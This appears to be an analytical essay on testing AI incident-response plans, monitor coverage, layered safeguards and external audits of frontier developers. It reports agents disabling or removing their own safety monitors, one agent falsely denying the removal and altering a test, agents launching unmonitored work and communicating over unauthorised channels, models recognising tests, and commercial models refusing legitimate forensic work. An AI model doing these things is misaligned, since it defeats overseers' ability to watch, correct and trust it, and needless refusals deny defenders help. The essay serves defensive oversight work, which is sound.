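The organisers also take away one thing the plan depends on. They might make the research manager unreachable, switch off the monitor on the storage server or disable the usual stop command. This is the quickest way to find hidden assumptions, such as that a particular person will answer the phone. They remove only one thing at a time because, if three were missing and the response failed, nobody could tell which one was essential.

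An outsider should choose how later exercises differ from the first. For example, the agent could leak data slowly instead of breaking in, or the first sign could be a phone call from an outside victim. The agencies' guide tells developers to set up channels for such reports. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, so developers have reason to test whether a stranger's call would reach the right engineer.

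### Costs, risks and the case for tabletops

Live tests can do damage. Amazon Web Services (2026) warns, in slides on NIST's website, that killing an agent "corrupts downstream state", meaning that it leaves other systems with half-finished or inconsistent work. It also notes that customers improvise containment during incidents. Together, these points favour careful testing, since a company that has never stopped its agents will have to learn during an emergency what stopping them breaks. The first tests should still run on systems the company can tolerate losing.

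Staff who know that some alerts are unannounced tests may treat a real one as a test. Developers can reduce this risk by requiring staff to pause the run before asking whether the alert was an exercise. Frequent tests also wear people out, which is a reason to use automated probes for most repeated testing and limit night-time calls to a few each year.

Large exercises are expensive. Garside, whose company supplied some of the technology, describes a five-day British military exercise in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026*. It took place in February 2026 and involved more than 2,500 people and over 5,000 virtual systems. A developer testing one response team needs nothing on this scale, but it could borrow two features. The teams defended copies of networks, so mistakes harmed nobody. Their scores depended partly on keeping systems available, as well as on detecting attacks and restoring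 services, so a team couldn't do well by disconnecting everything. A developer's exercise should likewise count unnecessary stops, because a company that earns its money from research won't keep a plan for long if it halts all research at every false alarm.

Tabletops are still worth holding. In the invented case, the longest delay was the 30 minutes two managers spent arguing about what to stop. An hour's discussion beforehand could have prevented most of that delay. In September, OpenAI's staff were unsure whether they should end a run that hadn't stopped automatically. A facilitator who had asked "What if the automatic stop doesn't happen?" would probably have exposed the confusion. The head of Army Cyber Command left the Army's tabletop with 19 points to think about or improve. Some steps, such as notifying a foreign government, are hard to rehearse in any other way.

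Tabletops would be more demanding if the facilitator gave participants a night's worth of real alerts, with one serious incident among them, and asked which they would act on. This would test whether people recognise the alert that matters, the step that failed on 27 June, though it still wouldn't test the monitor.

Some live drills also cost almost nothing. The Amazon slides suggest simulating an incident and having analysts retrieve the evidence. OpenAI took 54 days to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal. A developer that deletes its logs after 30 days would fail a drill on that scenario within minutes, because the logs from the day of entry would already be gone.

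### Evidence that would settle the question

Outsiders could judge a plan much better if the developer published the results of all its exercises in a year, including the failures. For each exercise, they would need to know what staff knew in advance, how the organisers had defined failure, which safeguard they removed, and how long the agent or its stand-in remained active. The developer would have to list the exercises before it had any results, since otherwise it could report only the ones it passed.

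Different parts of the plan need different amounts of evidence. For stopping known agents and revoking their access, it is reasonable to ask for several hundred automated trials after each major change of model or environment. Developers cannot test human decisions that often. A dozen varied, unannounced exercises a year would be a serious effort, and even if staff passed them all, a failure rate of 22% would remain possible. The developer would also need to present its record of real alerts, including how many dismissed alerts turned out to be genuine. If staff had dismissed most of the genuine alerts, no number of successful tabletop exercises would make up for that.

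## Assumptions that can fail without anyone noticing

A failure is silent if it produces no signal in normal operation or in the usual tests. The part that failed may be the one that should have reported the failure. In the invented case, a monitor that never covered the storage server would not alert anyone to that gap. A failure can also be silent because nobody has used the part since it stopped working, as with an old phone number for the supplier's security team. By contrast, people discovered the takeover of OpenAI's package server because the overloaded server became unavailable and they had to repair it.

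A developer can detect many silent failures by having a safeguard send a signal while it is working, so that a missing signal means something is wrong. For example, a monitor could send a message every minute, and a separate system could stop the run if a message didn't arrive. The separate system would need its own list of the runs it should be receiving messages about, and the agents would have to be unable to send the messages themselves.

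### Monitors that agents weakened

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases from October 2026 in which OpenAI's agents weakened systems meant to catch misbehaviour while doing ordinary coding work. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts to the security team because it took a researcher's instruction not to send messages on the workplace chat app as permission to do so. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it hadn't.

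Simple checks would have missed both changes. In the first case, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026), the monitor kept recording its findings but nobody received them, so a check that it was running would have passed. In the second, the agent also altered the automated test that should have caught the removal. Neither case received OpenAI's highest severity rating, the only one that pages the security team immediately, and neither run stopped automatically.

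OpenAI has also seen several cases in which a monitored agent launched new software with monitoring turned off. OpenAI had, in effect, assumed that a monitored agent would start only monitored work. According to smartMania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, OpenAI doesn't require monitoring for evaluations of its weaker models. Such a gap can therefore go unnoticed, because a job without a monitor may be legitimate.

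OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case for each category of workload and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet the requirement. Like Control Room's refusals, this would expose a failure that might otherwise go unnoticed. OpenAI could test the rule by launching a harmless job without a monitor and timing how long it runs before it is terminated.

OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation for the agents' behaviour. They may have followed instructions too eagerly or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that the company is developing evaluations to find out. The answer matters for training, because clearer instructions would help with the first problem but might do little about the second. The response plan needs the same check whichever explanation is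 right.

### How much the monitors covered

OpenAI once said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding traffic went unmonitored. The figure covered only coding, though a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was watching nearly everything its agents did. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were doing research evaluations, and on 29 October OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been active in those evaluations.

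A three-week audit of the monitoring by two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, produced a much lower figure. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimate that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* specifies that these models are at least as powerful as GPT-5.5. The remaining 6% to 25% of that traffic was outside the monitor's scope, apparently 60 to 250 times the share OpenAI had stated.

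The two statements measure different things, however:

| Figure | Traffic it describes | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99.9% monitored | Internal coding | OpenAI, before the audit |
| 99.2% eligible for monitoring | Internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | METR and Redwood Research |
| 75–94% eligible for monitoring | All agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | METR and Redwood Research |

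In the first two rows, which are the closest match, the auditors found 0.8% of coding traffic outside the monitor's scope, about eight times OpenAI's figure. They examined a later period and may have counted differently, so OpenAI's figure may have been correct when the company gave it. The low figure in the third row mostly reflects how much agent work falls outside coding.

Traffic can also be eligible for monitoring without anyone or anything reviewing it. METR estimated that a fault left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unwatched from May to July. If that fault affected traffic evenly, the share the monitor really saw was

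**0.992 × 0.90 ≈ 89%**

OpenAI's staff had spotted this problem before the audit and fixed it while the auditors were there. For some weeks, though, OpenAI missed about a ninth of what its coding agents did, while believing it was watching almost all of them.

A monitor raises no alerts about traffic it never receives, so a week without alerts could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed their traffic. A coverage percentage doesn't solve this, because a job missing from the monitor's records may also be missing from the total used to calculate the percentage. The total should come from a system independent of the monitor. Every request for model output goes through an inference engine, so OpenAI could compare the tokens its engines produced for each job with the tokens its monitor reviewed, and investigate every difference.

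OpenAI has since widened its monitoring considerably. It said in October that it monitors every reinforcement-learning run (training by trial and reward), every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as Astra. It said it also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most, but not all, workloads of other models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

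The auditors also found several ways agents could have hidden their actions from the monitor. OpenAI says it has patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research have not checked the patches. For at least one of these methods, they could not tell whether any agent had ever used it.

OpenAI has one good check for problems that its monitoring misses in the traffic it covers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI reviews a random 5% of the activity that its small first-stage detectors did not flag. If reviewers find three real problems in that sample, the detectors have probably missed about 3 / 0.05 = 60 in total. Rare problems are harder to catch this way. If the detectors miss ten incidents in a month, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that the sample includes none of them. Internal Codex traffic and training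 runs on the most advanced models skip the first screen and go straight to a more thorough reviewer, so the sample does not measure misses there.

### Models that recognise a test

Developers usually learn how often a model misbehaves by testing it, and they assume it will behave in much the same way outside tests. If the model can tell when it is being tested, even excellent test results may reveal little about how it behaves the rest of the time.

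In a joint 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. They then trained two models to read and reason about a set of rules against such behaviour before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. OpenAI warned that part of this improvement might have come from the models getting better at recognising tests.

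A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, while behaving naturally in the rest. Then

**true rate = observed rate / (1 − r)**

With an observed rate of 0.4%, the true rate of covert actions would be 0.8% if the model recognised half its tests, and 4% if it recognised nine in ten. The study does not suggest that the model recognised tests that often. But the test score would be 0.4% in every case, so it can't show which true rate is correct.

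A model that recognizes a test may behave less safely in it than in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company found this somewhat surprising and suggests that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose may help explain the gap. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models. But a response plan also needs the actual rate in real use, so that staff know how many alerts to expect from 20,000 agents.

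Developers can check whether a model behaves differently in tests by turning decisions that agents faced in real work into test cases and comparing how often the model behaves well in each setting. They can also mix test transcripts with real ones and ask the model to tell them apart. If it does this well, its good behaviour in the tests deserves less weight. Developers have to repeat these checks for each new model because, as OpenAI notes, an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

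### Reasoning that becomes harder to read

Much of today's monitoring depends on a model's written reasoning being a fair guide to what it is about to do. smartMania reports that when OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, the company conceded that the model's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Without that admission, the change would be easy to miss, because a monitor that reads less informative reasoning raises fewer alerts, which looks like progress.

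Astra's reasoning was still useful in the October case. The agent openly considered whether the monitor should stay on before removing it, though it later denied the removal. Someone who read only its messages to the programmer would have learned less than someone who read its reasoning. One case can't show how often this holds, and cases in which the reasoning revealed nothing are less likely to become public.

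A developer can measure whether its agents' reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. It can collect runs in which it knows from other evidence, such as server logs, that the agent did something forbidden, then compare the share a monitor catches from the reasoning alone with the share it catches from the actions alone. If the share caught from reasoning falls with each new model, the developer needs to rely more on monitoring actions. Using runs from the monitor's own alerts would hide the decline, because those include only the runs in which the reasoning was readable enough to flag.

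### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's approach as "defense in depth across the model lifecycle". If one safeguard misses something, another is meant to catch it. This helps less if the safeguards fail for the same reasons.

Say that a firewall and a monitor each miss 5% of escape attempts. If their misses are independent, both miss the same attempt 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or 25 times in 10,000. Now let a fifth of each layer's misses come from one shared cause, such as a stolen password that opens both systems. That cause defeats both layers in 1% of attempts. The remaining 4% of misses are still independent, so the total is about

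**1% + (4% × 4%) = 1.16%**

This is 116 failures in 10,000, more than four times as many. Adding a third layer with the same weakness barely helps:

| Layers, each missing 5% | All independent | A fifth of misses from one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 5% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.16% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.01% |

However many layers the developer adds, the failure rate can't fall below 1% until somebody removes the shared cause.

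In OpenAI's research environment, different safeguards could fail for the same reason. The sandboxes and the network rules both made an exception for the package server, and many workloads used the same credential for it, which in June gave agents a starting point for becoming administrators. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that safeguards for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must overlap and be independent of one another. It also warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps, so layers that were once independent may not remain so.

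The number of layers in a monitoring system can also mislead, because the layers may filter cases in sequence. The four that OpenAI describes largely work this way: in general, an early stage has to flag a case before a later one investigates it. If two such stages each miss 5% of real problems independently, together they miss 1 − 0.95^2, or nearly 10%. The later stages save computing and spare staff from false alarms, but they can't catch a problem that an earlier stage missed unless it is in the random sample.

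Layers can share a cause of failure without anyone noticing, because each layer can pass its own test. When one layer catches what another missed, the developer records a success and may never examine the layer that failed. A developer can find shared causes by planting 1,000 harmless forbidden actions and recording what each layer did with each one. If two layers miss 50 each and their failures are independent, about two or three of the missed actions should be the same. If 12 are the same, the layers probably share a weakness, and the developer can look for it by examining those 12 actions.

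### Defenders' tools

A plan may assume that staff can use AI models to investigate an incident, since a person can't read thousands of long agent transcripts in a night. Hugging Face tried this during the July attack, but commercial models refused to do the forensic work. The refusals were probably a side effect of safeguards against misuse, because the evidence from a break-in is full of commands that an attacker would ask for help with. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run.

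A security team's AI models may answer its ordinary questions every day but refuse to analyse evidence from a real attack. The team may then discover the problem only during an incident. It can test for this in an hour by giving the models the records of an old incident and checking whether they will analyse them. The team should repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the models, and keep an alternative model installed on its own machines.

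The AI systems that a developer uses to monitor and investigate incidents may run on the same models it has to stop. If the developer shuts down a whole family of models in an emergency, it could also shut down the system that reads the logs. Staff can check for this beforehand by listing which model each safeguard uses.

### Contractors

In Anthropic's July disclosures, the failed assumption was about another company's systems. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a security firm that ran test environments for Anthropic's models, left an internet connection live.

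A network connection left open by mistake during a test causes no error messages. It also makes the test run more smoothly, because with the connection closed, downloads fail and somebody has to find a workaround. Each company can reasonably believe that the other has checked the connection, so nobody has a reason to look until an agent reaches somebody's real system.

The check is a short script. Before each evaluation, it tries from inside the sandbox to contact a server the developer controls, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. The server should keep its own log, so the result doesn't depend on the script reporting correctly. The script also needs to run during the evaluation, in case somebody changes the settings halfway through. It would find a connection that somebody had left open, but not an unknown flaw of the kind OpenAI's agents used, so a supervised escape attempt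 is also worthwhile.

### Victims who don't know

Developers may count on an outside victim to notice an intrusion and complain. Hugging Face did notice, but it runs a large technical platform with its own security staff. Other people whose accounts the July agents used were much less likely to find out.

From 9 to 13 July, the agents stored files in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account's password had been public for some time, so its owner would at most have seen a successful login. OpenAI identified the account about a week later, during its investigation. Separately, on 26 May, agents found six Hugging Face access tokens that users had accidentally exposed and used them to create a storage area on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. It described the May episode in its report of 26 August, three months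 later.

In both cases, the developer had the only good record of what had happened. If it hadn't logged the connection, or had already deleted the logs, nobody could have told the owner. Legislation may not close this gap. The Vanguard USA describes a Senate bill, S. 5601, that would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report within 72 hours any security incident that poses an acute risk to national security. An agent that uses somebody's storage account without their knowledge would rarely meet that test.

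A developer could rehearse this part of its plan with a willing outside company. A stand-in for the agent would log in to the company's system with a planted password, and the developer's incident team would not know which company was involved. The organisers would then record whether the team identified the right company from the developer's logs, how long the warning took to reach the company, and whether the company had noticed anything itself.

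### METR's inspection of four developers

All the checks described so far depend on a developer wanting to find its own gaps. METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) shows how much an outsider can find and under what conditions.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how each company used and monitored AI internally. METR then asked whether the companies' agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. "Means" covered what harmful actions the agents could take, "motive" whether they might attempt them, and "opportunity" whether they could succeed despite the safeguards.

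METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small deployment, but not a very robust one. This suggests that a company could probably have ended such a deployment if it had looked for one, but it is less clear that the company would have known to look. A small group of agents that does little damage and uses little computing power may never trigger a search. An executive who reads only that the deployment would not be very robust could miss this.

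In the July incident, four months after the assessment, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated through an unauthorised channel for days without anyone at the company noticing. This supports the more worrying half of METR's finding. The incident didn't fully meet METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running.

METR discloses several limits of its inspection. Companies could leave the pilot silently, so readers can't tell whether any took part besides the four named. The companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information, and METR noted this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it says its need for good relations with companies affected these choices. However, the companies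 had no right to approve the final report, which METR considers an improvement on some earlier arrangements.

### Embedded evaluators

The audit of OpenAI's monitoring went deeper than the Frontier Risk Report, but the public learned less from it. The researchers could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the auditors could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is sensible because the details could help someone get past the monitor, but outsiders can't tell whether a summary omits an attack method or an embarrassing number.

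Later agreements deal with part of this. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months. One of the team's questions is whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its controls. Astra's launch put that assumption in doubt. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

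Apollo Research also secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or the team can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so in its report.

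thezvi welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but objects that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, which was access like an employee's. The difference matters for silent failures in particular. An evaluator with access to a set list of systems can test those systems well. An employee who wanders through the company's internal discussions may come across a server that isn't on anyone's list. Even so, a team that stays for four months has a much better chance of this than one that visits for six days.

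OpenAI says the first pilot assessments will focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. They may show whether a monitor would raise an alert, but they wouldn't show whether the people who received it would stop the run, which is where the response failed on 27 June.

### Required audits

Inspectors who depend on a company's permission are in a weak position because, as a reader commented below METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report, the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR had the same difficulty in its later study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and that METR said the public version left out some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

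A legal duty to undergo audits would prevent companies from quietly dropping them, because a missing report would be a breach. It would also let auditors publish unwelcome findings without the risk of not being invited back. But auditors would still depend on the company for access. An auditor who worked from the company's own list of models would have missed the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked in July, and would have certified the shutdown as complete.

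An audit can reduce this risk by starting from records that the company keeps for other reasons. Computing is expensive, so developers keep good records of its use. An auditor could pick a random sample of those records and, for each one, ask which model was running, who was responsible and where the monitoring log is. Any computing that nobody can explain would be a finding. The auditor has to choose the sample after the period it covers, or the company could prepare for it.

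The Straits Times reports that companies worry inspectors could carry secrets to rivals. An auditor could address much of this concern by keeping the methods confidential and publishing three numbers: the share of sampled jobs with a complete monitoring log, how many planted actions reached a person, and how many of the auditor's questions the company declined to answer. Without the last number, a company could get a clean report by restricting what the auditor can inspect.
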